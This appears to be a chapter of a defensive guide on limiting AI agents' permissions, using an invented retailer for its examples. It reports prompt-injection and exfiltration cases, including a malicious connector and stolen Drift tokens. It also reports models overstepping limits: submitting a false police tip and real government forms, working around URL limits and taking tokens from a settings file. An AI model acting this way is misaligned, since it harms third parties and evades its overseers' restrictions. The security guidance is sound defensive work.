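With Gmail, the retailer would have to enforce the rule by leaving the sending tool out of the connector, but anyone who got hold of the token could still send email. Vendors also change their permissions from time to time. Before an agent goes live, someone should try each forbidden operation on a test account with the agent's credential and confirm that the platform blocks it.

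### Email

Anyone who knows an email address can put text in its inbox. Surapani and colleagues use the inbox as their example of a system that an agent acts on and that can also expose it to hostile instructions. A general company mailbox is riskier than most because it also receives password-reset links and login codes. An injected instruction could make the agent request a password reset for the online shop and then read the reset link. The retailer therefore gives the support agent a mailbox that receives only customers' tickets, and registers no other accounts to that address.

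Once the recipient's mail server has accepted an email, the sender can't reliably recall it. An agent may send an email it shouldn't even when nobody has attacked it. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that its model Opus 4.6 had, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks.

Restricting agents to approved recipients is the most effective limit. The support agent can already reply only to the ticket's sender, and the marketing agent may write only to customer lists that a manager has saved. The content agent has no reason to send email. The retailer also withholds permission to change mailbox settings, because an agent with that permission could forward every future message to a stranger. Google and Microsoft both keep this permission separate from permission to read mail.

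A sending cap limits the damage when the recipients are acceptable but the messages are wrong. The number of messages that get out is roughly the agent's sending rate multiplied by the time staff take to notice and stop it. If that takes 15 minutes, an agent sending 50 messages a minute will send 750, while one sending 20 an hour will send five.

The second figure assumes that the software spaces the messages evenly. Many caps count messages within each clock hour, so an agent could send 20 at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00. A cap that releases one message every three minutes prevents this. If nobody notices a problem, 20 messages an hour still adds up to 480 a day, so the retailer also needs a daily cap.

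The marketing agent's cap has to be on recipients rather than tool calls, because a single call can start a campaign to all 80,000 contacts. The support agent needs a looser cap than 20 an hour. If it answers 70 tickets in its busiest hour (an invented figure, like the others for the retailer), a cap of 90 leaves some room but lets about 23 bad replies out in 15 minutes. Email providers' limits exist mainly to stop spam and are too high to help much. For example, Google Workspace has allowed 2,000 messages a day from one account.

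Delayed sending gives staff a chance to cancel. The retailer could hold each campaign for an hour, then send it to 500 people and wait another half hour before sending the rest. If a manager asked for a warning to 1,900 rucksack buyers and the waiting campaign lists 80,000 recipients, staff can easily spot the mistake, but somebody has to check. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or release the campaign itself.

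### Workplace chat

Outsiders can reach an agent through chat programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, as they can through email, even though most of the people writing in them are employees. Companies often share channels with suppliers and contractors, and many channels receive automatic posts that copy text from outside. If the retailer's help desk posts each new ticket in a channel called "support-alerts", an agent that reads the channel will read text written by customers.

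How much an agent can read depends on the type of token it uses. In Slack, an app with its own bot token can read only the conversations it belongs to, whereas a token that lets it act for an employee may give it access to everything that employee can see, including private messages. The bot token is the better choice for the retailer, which adds the agent to named channels and keeps it out of any used to discuss pay, security or legal matters.

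An agent's posts can do harm because colleagues tend to trust them. A message asking the finance team to pay an invoice today looks more credible in an internal channel than in an email from a stranger. Slack has a separate permission that lets an app change the name and picture shown with each post, and the retailer withholds it so that the agent can't impersonate a manager. The retailer also withholds the permission to post in public channels that the app hasn't joined.

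Many chat programs fetch a preview of any web address that someone posts. A link with customer data in its address can therefore leak the data before anyone clicks, much as the image did in the Salesforce attack. Slack lets the sending software turn previews off for each message, and the connector should always do so.

### Live customer chat

A visitor to the retailer's website can message the agent anonymously and get an immediate reply. An attacker can therefore try dozens of phrasings in an hour, adjusting each one to the last reply. The retailer limits messages per session and sessions from one source, and allows order lookups only after the customer logs in.

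Delays and drafts suit this channel less well because the customer is waiting. One compromise is for the agent to suggest replies that an employee edits and sends, which still saves typing. Another is to let the agent answer alone on a few subjects, such as delivery times and sizes, and transfer everything else to a person.

These settings don't control what the agent promises. It could tell customers they have 60 days to return a jacket when the policy allows 30, in messages sent to the right people at a normal rate. The refund tool will reject a claim on day 45, but by then the customer has relied on the answer. If 200 customers each want £60 back, the retailer faces £12,000 in claims, which its £100 limit on refunds does not prevent.

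### What a company is answerable for when its agent speaks

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after the trip.

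Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over a statement that a customer relied on at a loss. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

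The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and the sum was small. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so it would apply to a language model as well as to an older scripted program. The airline lost despite the link to the correct policy, which suggests that a retailer can't fix a wrong answer by linking to the right one.

Two later rulings concern false claims that chatbots made about third parties, rather than customers they misled. In May 2025 a court in Georgia decided in OpenAI's favour after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement allegation against the radio host Mark Walters. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong, and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok used its own X account to publish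 a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

The retailer's position is closer to that of Air Canada and xAI than to OpenAI's. A general warning about errors probably counts for less when a shop answers questions about its own returns policy, because the shop is inviting customers to rely on the answer. But customers can't rely on everything the agent says. Someone who tricks an agent into offering a £400 coat for £1 would find it much harder to persuade a court that the offer was believable.

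A bot's false reply can also harm a company without leading to a lawsuit. In April 2025 users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. When one wrote to support, a bot signing as "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and some customers announced that they were cancelling before the company corrected the error. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and said that the company would label AI-written support replies.

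Labelling is honest, but users would still have received a false answer. Software can address this more directly by inserting the retailer's approved wording whenever a customer asks about returns, prices or guarantees, and passing the question to a person when no approved wording covers it. The agent can still write the rest of the reply. The approved wording makes some conversations stiff. The software will also sometimes miss a policy question, so staff should read a sample of replies each week.

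### Social media and the company website

An agent that manages a social media account reads comments, mentions and private messages from anyone on the platform. Its posts can reach far more people than follow the account, and deleting a post doesn't remove screenshots of it. X lets a developer choose between permission to read only, to read and post, or to read, post and use private messages. None of these options lets an agent prepare a post without being able to publish it.

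The retailer solves this by never giving the content agent the credential for the social account. The agent writes posts into a scheduling tool, which holds the credential, and an employee releases each post. Replies to comments go through the same queue, because a clumsy answer to an angry customer can spread as widely as a bad advertisement. The retailer leaves private messages to the support agent, which can treat them as tickets.

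The website's content management system (the software in which staff write and publish pages) often offers better controls. In WordPress, for example, a Contributor can write drafts but can't publish them, an Author can publish their own articles, and an Editor can change or delete everyone's. The content agent needs only the Contributor role. A Contributor also can't edit an article once it's published, so the agent can't alter text that a person has approved. Staff then have to correct typing errors in published articles themselves, but that seems acceptable.

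With a broader role, the agent could cause much more harm than a bad article would. On an ordinary single-site WordPress installation, Editors can put scripts into pages. A hostile script on the retailer's site would run in each visitor's browser and might copy card details as customers type them. The content system may also contain unpublished prices or announcements, so the agent should see only the articles it is working on.

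Some companies automatically post every new article to their social accounts or include it in a newsletter. Whoever rates the permission to publish a page should count those readers as well as the website's.

### Why a browser is an unrestricted outgoing channel

Software can check the recipient field in an email tool against a list. A browser tool instead takes clicks, keystrokes and web addresses, and a click that opens a menu on one page can file a complaint with a regulator on another. Public forms need no login, so limits on the retailer's credentials don't stop an agent with an ordinary browser from sending text to any organisation with a contact form.

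Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of behaviour that the company found by reviewing transcripts, including models submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. The police website marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

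The model had broken no explicit rule about forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

A more complete list might not have helped. In a separate test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. Search Engine Journal reports that it submitted the form several times anyway, because it expected another confirmation page. According to Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, the forms went to a government website that Anthropic didn't name. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, describes a federal form. The model apparently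 meant to obey but misjudged which button was the last one. An instruction can't prevent that kind of error, because the model has to recognise when the instruction applies.

In a third case, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that, according to a State Department official, an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. Because Anthropic withheld the agencies' names, it isn't clear whether these applications came from the same test.

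These were a developer's tests, and many involved unclear or impossible tasks, so they can't show how often a shop's agent would do such things. But unclear tasks are common in shops too. An employee who tells the content agent to "get our listing on that directory corrected" may not know whether the directory has a form, what information the form requires or who reads it.

Even a browser that can't submit forms can leak data through the addresses of the pages it opens, as link previews can in a chat program. One defence is to restrict which addresses the agent can open. Willison (2026) describes the page-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude chat product, which opens only addresses that the user has typed or that the companion search tool has returned. This restriction is meant to stop an attacker from getting the model to build a new address out of private data, but the security researcher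 Ayush Paul still found a flaw in the design.

Anthropic has since gone further and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It also dropped some public tests and moved others offline. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* adds that the company now heavily restricts its page-fetching tool and has built software to detect and block the behaviours in its report. The software blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic tested it on them, but this was a fairly easy test because the company built it with those cases in mind.

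The retailer doesn't give any of its agents a full browser. The content agent gets a search tool and a tool that fetches pages from the search results, and neither can fill in a form. The agent also has no access to customer records, so a leaked web address would reveal little. If a supplier offers only a website for checking stock, the retailer can set up a browser that opens only that site and has no saved logins for anything else. If the task involves a form, the agent fills it in and an employee submits it.

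### Test systems, live systems and database copies

Anthropic, quoted by Anderson, calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The practice form that failed to load suggests a general risk that when a test system breaks, a persistent agent may carry on in the live one if it has access. The coding agent that deleted the PocketOS database had also started in a test environment.

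Calling a system "test" in the agent's instructions therefore isn't enough. The retailer puts its test systems on a separate network with no route to the live ones, and gives them credentials that the live systems don't accept. A test mail server stores outgoing messages without delivering them. The test order system uses invented customers with email addresses ending in example.com, a domain reserved for such purposes. Copying the real customer list would be quicker, but one wrong setting could then send a trial campaign to real people.

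In live operation, the runtime should also have its own server or isolated environment. If the support agent can run commands on the machine that hosts the shop's website, it may find the website's passwords there. Some companies create a new environment for each task and delete it afterwards, so that nothing an attacker leaves behind remains for the next ticket.

An agent that mostly looks things up can work from a read-only copy of the database, which receives each change from the live one a moment later. The agent can't change data in the copy, even if someone tricks it into trying, and a badly designed query can't slow down the shop. The retailer can also leave out columns such as phone numbers and dates of birth.

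A read-only copy doesn't protect privacy, since an agent can disclose anything it can read. The copy can also be out of date. If it runs 30 seconds behind and a customer sends two tickets about the same jacket, the agent could pay the first refund, look up the order for the second ticket and see no refund. So the live order system has to enforce the rule of one refund per order when the refund call arrives. A copy also can't replace a backup, because a mistaken deletion in the live database reaches the copy moments later.

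### Permitted internet destinations

Isolation also has to cover outgoing traffic. The retailer routes each agent's connections through a proxy, a server that passes on requests to approved destinations and refuses all others. The proxy runs on a different machine from the agent, so the agent can't edit the list of approved destinations. The support agent needs to reach only the help desk, the order system and the company that supplies its model.

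Lists like this work against an attacker whose server isn't on them, but they are weaker when an approved destination serves many customers. If the retailer allows a popular file-sharing site, it allows uploads to the attacker's account there as well as to its own. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with Claude's code execution environment, which could reach Anthropic's API. His injected instructions included an attacker's API key, and the environment uploaded a user's data to the attacker's Anthropic account.

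A proxy can usually read only a site's name, because encryption hides the rest of the request. It can decrypt the traffic to check which account a request uses, but this takes work to set up and exposes sensitive data to one more machine. For most small companies, approving fewer sites is easier.

Services that forward visitors to other sites need particular care. Anthropic limits the length of the addresses that some of its fetching tools accept, partly to make injection attacks harder. Search Engine Journal reports that several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, got around the limit with free link-shortening services. The retailer should leave forwarding services off its list and check the final destination after any redirect. It should also review the list regularly, because an approved domain can expire and pass to a new owner, as happened in the Salesforce attack.

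### Vetting and pinning a connector

Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for presenting a system to an agent as a set of tools. The software that does this is called an MCP server, although it often runs on the same computer as the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those 16 months, tools that change something grew from 27% to 65% of use. General-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer drove the increase.

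Stein estimated use from download counts, which were available for about a quarter of the tools, and couldn't observe whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the figures are at best a rough guide to what agents do in shops and marketing departments. They do show that read-only connectors are no longer the norm.

Connectors are easy to install without approval. Cross reports that 32.9% of respondents to Salt Security's survey had found unauthorised or misconfigured MCP servers in their systems in the past year. Unofficial connectors also tend to appear before official ones. Stein cites a Google Calendar connector that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools. An employee who wanted the feature in January 2025 would have had to trust code written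 by a stranger.

Before approving a connector, the retailer should check who publishes it and prefer one published by the company whose system it connects to. It should then list every tool the connector offers, including those the agent doesn't need, and check what credentials the connector requires. It is a bad sign if a connector for reading web statistics requires administrator rights. Someone should also read the tool descriptions in full, because the runtime adds them to the model's input, where a hostile description works like any other injected instruction.

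The connector needs its own limits. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that MCP servers often run with broad access to the computer they are on. The retailer runs each server in an isolated environment where it can reach one business system and no other files.

Stein also found signs that AI had helped to write 62% of the new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. With this help, people can publish connectors faster than anyone can review them, and a polished description is no longer much evidence that the author understood the code. AI help doesn't itself make a server unsafe.

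A connector can change after it passes review. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark. Its first 15 versions worked as advertised, but the sixteenth added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer's address. Companies that installed updates automatically would have started leaking their email.

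Pinning prevents this. The retailer records the exact version it has reviewed, along with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The runtime won't start a connector whose hash doesn't match. The retailer pins the packages the connector depends on in the same way, and keeps its own copy of everything in case the publisher withdraws a version. Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so somebody has to review updates on a schedule and deal with urgent ones quickly.

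Pinning works less well when another company hosts the connector, because the retailer never has the code. The retailer can still store a hash of the tool names, descriptions and arguments, and suspend the connector if any of them changes. This check can't detect a change in what a tool does if the host leaves those details the same, so the retailer relies mainly on the host's honesty and on their contract.

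Even a well-chosen connector restricts only the calls that pass through it. In a case involving the network-security company NordLayer, a connector withheld some documentation pages from an assistant, but the assistant got them anyway through an API token. Something similar happened in one of Anthropic's tests. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photograph had been taken, and Engadget reports that it couldn't click links on a local government's property map as a person could. It found working access tokens in a settings file that the map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly.

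The retailer could make the same mistake with its own help pages. Suppose the connector hides draft policies from the support agent, but its token can read every page, and a copy of that token sits in a file the agent can open. If the agent can't find an answer through the connector, it may use the token to read the drafts directly from the website. To prevent this, the retailer has to store the token where the agent can't read it and use one that the website doesn't allow to open drafts.

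## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

The retailer has to choose which account a token belongs to, even if the agent can't read the token. Its support agent could share a service account (an account for software rather than a person) with other programs, or log in as an employee. It could also have its own agent identity, using either its own rights or delegated access, which lets it act on behalf of a named person within that person's rights.

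The table shows what each choice means for a refund. Maya Osei, who is as invented as the retailer, supervises its support team.

| Arrangement | What the order system's log shows | Whose rights apply | What happens when Osei leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | "shop-service issued a refund", as for every other program on the account | The account's, which have to cover what all the programs need | The account keeps working. If she knew the password, staff have to change it in every program |
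| Employee's own login | "Maya Osei issued a refund", whether she or the agent did it | All of Osei's | The agent stops when IT closes her account, unless IT leaves the account open for the agent |
| Agent identity with its own rights | "support-agent issued a refund" | The agent's | The agent keeps working but needs a new owner |
| Agent identity with delegated access | "support-agent issued a refund for Maya Osei", if the system records both names | Only those that both Osei and the agent have | The agent can no longer act for her, but can still act for her colleagues |

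Suppose the support agent, a stock-counting script and the returns form all share the "shop-service" account, and 40 unexplained refunds appear overnight. The log lists the same account for every refund, and staff can't disable that account without stopping all three programs. Microsoft warns that secrets shared between agents make revocation slow and incomplete.

Letting an agent use an employee's login takes the least work to set up, because nobody has to create an account or choose its permissions. But Osei can change prices and export customer records, so an agent logged in as her can do both, even though the retailer decided not to allow it to do either. She may also be blamed for refunds the agent issued, or blame it for refunds she issued herself. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same objection to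 agents that run under a user's local account.

### Why banks can't tell an agent from its customer

Banks face this problem as owners of the systems that agents log in to. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that customers of major American banks were giving personal AI agents their usernames and passwords. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* says the agents were largely following their users' instructions, but some appeared to do things their users hadn't approved, such as calling the bank with a complaint. According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble distinguishing one agent from another, or an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue.

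David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, objected that sharing a password with an agent may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack. That seems right for most of these cases, but the distinction doesn't help the bank much, because a customer's own agent, a malfunctioning agent and a thief can all present the same password.

Several banks are therefore blocking agents that use customers' logins. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Schwab is developing a separate connection through MCP that will let agents read balances but not move money. Citigroup already permits read-only access through approved data-sharing providers. A separate connection lets a bank limit or cut off the agent without locking out the customer.

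### How common shared and borrowed identities are

In a January 2026 survey, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, asked 228 IT and security professionals how an agent's identity is typically represented when the agent acts (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*).

| Answer | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity (one for a piece of software) | 52% |
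| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174% because organisations could give more than one. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so it does not establish Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity. A company with fifty agents on dedicated identities and one on a shared account would count once under each. Some workload identities may also belong to a single agent. The figures do show that many companies let at least some of their agents share or borrow identities.

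Only 32% of respondents to a survey paid for by Aembit could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. The survey's summary says the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" them, which is too strong, since some may have been able to do so fairly clearly. A third of respondents didn't know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and another 9% said it rarely or never did. Aembit sells identity management for agents and helped to write the questions.

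Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's own permissions typically determined its access, while 23% said the permissions of the person making the request did.

### Choosing between the agent's rights and a person's

The retailer gives each agent its own identity. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the six security agencies also recommend this. The retailer then decides for each task whether the agent should use its own rights or someone else's. The support agent uses its own rights for routine refunds because the written refund policy covers them.

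Delegated access works better when people with different rights give work to the same agent. Suppose the marketing agent is allowed to read customers' spending records, and an intern who is not allowed to read them asks it for the 50 biggest spenders. If the agent uses its own rights, the email platform supplies the list and the intern gets around the restriction. The agent is then a confused deputy, even though nobody has attacked it. If the agent has only the intern's delegated rights, the platform refuses the request.

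A customer can delegate access as well. When she logs in to live chat, the support agent can get a token that represents her, and the order system will return only her orders, so the retailer no longer depends on the runtime to enforce that limit. The token can't cover the refund, though, because customers have no right to issue refunds and so can't delegate that right to the agent.

Delegation doesn't prevent prompt injection. If Osei asks the agent to work through her tickets and one contains a hidden instruction, the agent can follow it using any permission that both she and the agent have. The token's scope therefore has to be narrow as well.

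### How a token is issued, narrowed, used and revoked

OAuth can tie a token to one person, one agent and one task. Suppose a customer wants £180 back for a faulty coat on order 51907. Because this is over £100, Osei has to approve it. An authorisation server, the software that issues tokens, is usually part of the login service that a company already uses. The process goes as follows:

1. The runtime proves to the authorisation server that it is running the support agent. It could send a stored password, but anyone with a copy could do the same. With SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, the runtime instead presents a short-lived signed credential that it gets after the platform has checked which program is running.
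2. Osei logs in to the help desk with her password and a second factor, and approves the refund. The help desk gives the runtime a short-lived token that represents her and that only the authorisation server accepts.
3. The runtime asks for a narrower token. In OAuth token exchange, it sends Osei's token, the agent's own token, the scope it wants and the name of the system it wants to use.
4. The authorisation server checks both tokens and issues a new one. The scope should contain only operations that Osei may perform, that the agent may perform and that the runtime requested.
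5. The runtime attaches the new token to the refund call. The order system checks who signed it, whether it is meant for the order system, whether it has expired and whether it covers this refund.
6. The token expires after five minutes. For another large refund, the runtime has to start again with a new approval.
7. If Osei withdraws her approval before the call runs, the authorisation server revokes the token.

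The rule in step 4 is an intersection of three sets:

$$S_{\text{token}} = S_{\text{person}} \cap S_{\text{agent}} \cap S_{\text{request}}$$

The token-exchange standard doesn't require this rule, so the retailer has to configure its authorisation server to apply it. Without the second set, the agent could obtain any of Osei's rights, including the customer export.

The finished token is a short signed text. Its main fields might look like this, with the times written in a readable form:

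| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | retailer-login | The authorisation server that issued the token |
| `sub` | maya.osei | The person represented |
| `act` | support-agent | The holder, which acts for her |
| `aud` | order-system | The only system that should accept the token |
| `scope` | refunds.create | The permitted operation |
| `authorization_details` | Order 51907, at most £180 | The particular refund |
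| `cnf` | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | The key that the holder has to prove it controls |
| `iat` | 3 December 2026, 14:02 | Time of issue |
| `exp` | 3 December 2026, 14:07 | Expiry |

The scope alone would let the agent refund any order for five minutes. The `authorization_details` field, from an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, limits the token to one order and one amount, but only if the order system reads the field and enforces it. If the system doesn't support the extension, the retailer can have its connector check the order and amount, but this won't limit calls that bypass the connector.

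An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which means it works for anyone who has a copy. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a private key that the runtime keeps, and the token's `cnf` field holds the key's fingerprint. The runtime signs a short proof for each request, and the order system checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce the signature, but someone who takes over the runtime still can.

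Nobody approves the individual call for a routine £60 refund, so the token names the support agent in the `sub` field and has no `act` field. Its limit is £100. Microsoft advises companies to keep an agent's identity stable and put time limits on its rights, rather than create a new identity for each task. Staff can then find all the support agent's refunds under one name, even though it used a different token for each.

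### Expiry, refresh tokens and fixed keys

Many services also issue a refresh token, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Access tokens often last about an hour, while refresh tokens can last for months. A thief who steals the refresh token and any other secret the service requires with it can keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the refresh token. Short-lived access tokens therefore give little protection if the refresh token is stored in the same file.

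Revocation can also take time to take effect. Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry and don't query the authorisation server for revocation. If the order system works this way, a revoked five-minute token could remain usable for up to five minutes, and a revoked one-hour token for up to an hour.

Even a credential that expires after five minutes may give an attacker enough time. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's agent searched public code on GitHub, found a company's leaked secret and logged in with it. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent began taking data from the cloud storage where the company kept passwords and keys. Short expiry helps more with old leaks, because a five-minute token will almost certainly have expired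 by the time someone finds it in published code.

Some business systems offer only an API key, a fixed string that works until someone replaces it. NIST warns that such keys don't prove who is calling and give broad access. If the retailer has to use one, it should create a separate key for each agent with the narrowest permissions available, and replace the keys on a schedule. The connector should fetch the key from a vault (a protected store for secrets) and attach it to each call. The runtime can still use short-lived tokens to reach the connector.

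### Passwords that the model can read

A coding assistant's software sent a company's passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes the case, which a NordLayer monitoring product uncovered. A quality-assurance engineer had asked the assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions told it to take one access token from a configuration file. The assistant read the whole file each time, including production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

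Later the assistant opened a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all the computer's environment variables (program settings that often include passwords) and exposed more credentials. Afterwards it recommended replacing them. But NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika points out that agents don't retain rules between sessions, so a warning in one session may have no effect on the next.

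The company could have avoided most of this exposure by giving the assistant a separate token for that project and no access to any other credential. The retailer's runtime keeps credentials out of the model's input, but this is harder with coding agents because they write and run commands that may contain passwords.

Saved commands can leak the passwords again. When a developer tells Claude Code to run a command without asking in future, it stores the full command in a settings file, including any password. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security firm Apiiro found public copies of these files in 103,617 GitHub repositories, and that the files exposed secrets in 1,994 of them, or about 2%. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of shared code, but the protection doesn't carry over when someone copies the project to another computer.

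### The theft of Drift's tokens

Attackers can steal a company's access tokens from a supplier even if the company protects its own computers. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, and many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. In August 2025 attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Salesloft to pose as Drift and enter those customers' Salesforce accounts. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that such tokens can provide lasting access without a password or second login factor.

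*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the theft. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data, including support cases and user details. They then searched it for cloud access keys, passwords and other credentials that might give them access to more systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

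On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, twelve days after the thefts began. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens. A customer who read only that alert would have had little reason to check for stolen data. On 28 August, Google extended its warning to every token stored in Drift or connected to it, because the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

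Separate, limited connections reduced the harm in two ways. The attackers could reach only the Workspace accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. Google could also advise Salesforce customers to examine the activity of the "Drift connection user". A company that had connected Drift through a sales manager's ordinary login would have had to separate the attackers' queries from the manager's own.

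Token expiry would have helped less, because the thieves had refresh tokens. Accepting the tokens only from Drift's own servers would probably have stopped many of the requests, since the network addresses Google linked to the attack include many exit points for Tor, which hides where traffic comes from. Customers would also have lost less if they had narrowed Drift's scopes to the records it needed.

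### A register of agents

The customers of Drift had to find out quickly which of their systems it could enter. A register of agents answers this if it lists every account and scope, along with each agent's owner, purpose and next review date. The retailer's register might look like this:

| Agent | Owner | Purpose | Accounts and scopes | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| support-agent | Maya Osei, support | Answer tickets and refund faulty goods | Help desk: read tickets, reply, add notes. Order system: read orders, issue refunds within limits | 1 February 2027 |
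| content-agent | Tom Reyes, publishing | Draft articles and posts | WordPress: Contributor. Scheduling tool: create drafts | 1 March 2027 |
| marketing-agent | Ines Falk, marketing | Prepare and send approved campaigns | Email platform: create campaigns, send to saved lists | 1 February 2027 |

The owner should be a named person who can explain why the agent needs each scope and who answers for the agent when something goes wrong. When that person leaves, the retailer searches the register for their name and appoints a successor before closing their account. At each review, the owner removes scopes that the agent no longer uses. If nobody needs the agent any more, the owner retires it by closing its accounts and revoking its tokens. For agents from a supplier, the retailer also records where the supplier stores the tokens.

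Many companies lack such a register. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 21% of organisations had a real-time register of their agents and 32% had records that weren't updated in real time. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, and 8% had none. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, commissioned by the agent-security company Token Security, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 82% of organisations had unknown agents running in their systems.

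### Finding agents that nobody approved

An employee can often connect an agent to a company account by clicking "Allow" on a consent page. Administrators of Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Slack can then see the connection in the account's list of connected apps. Every month, the retailer exports these lists and checks each connection and scope against its register.

Suppose the lists contain 61 apps. Staff recognise 56 as ordinary software the retailer has approved, and three more match the registered agents. The other two are an assistant that summarises meetings and one that a buyer has allowed to read and send her email. Staff also find an old connection, created for a trial, that still lets the content agent publish. They remove that connection, ask the two assistants' users what they need, and either register each assistant with narrower scopes or disconnect it. An agent that appears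 in the register but on none of the lists may no longer be in use, or it may be using a login that nobody recorded.

App lists don't always show which apps include agents. A project-planning tool that the retailer approved in 2023 may since have added an agent that uses the tool's existing permissions. Someone therefore has to check what the approved apps now do, starting with those that can send messages or change records.

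The lists also miss an agent that logs in with an employee's password, and usually one that uses an API key. To find these agents, the retailer checks its lists of active keys and looks for logins from unfamiliar devices or cloud servers. Commercial tools can search more widely. Okta for AI Agents, on general sale since April 2026, looks for unapproved agents and assigns them human owners, Forkast reports. TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* describes a NordLayer product that monitors employees' browsers and desktop programs and compares the AI services they use with an approved list. The product may find agents that app lists miss, but it also monitors what employees type, so a small retailer might reasonably start with the app lists.

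The retailer can prevent many unapproved connections by requiring an administrator to approve each new app. But if approval takes three weeks, some employees will give the agent their password instead, which makes the agent harder to find than an unapproved connection. Replying within a day or two would probably help more than making the form stricter. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

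### Where NIST's work stands

NIST is working on guidance that should eventually show companies how to build such arrangements with products they can buy. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes applying existing standards to agents and publishing a practice guide based on example systems built in NIST's laboratories.

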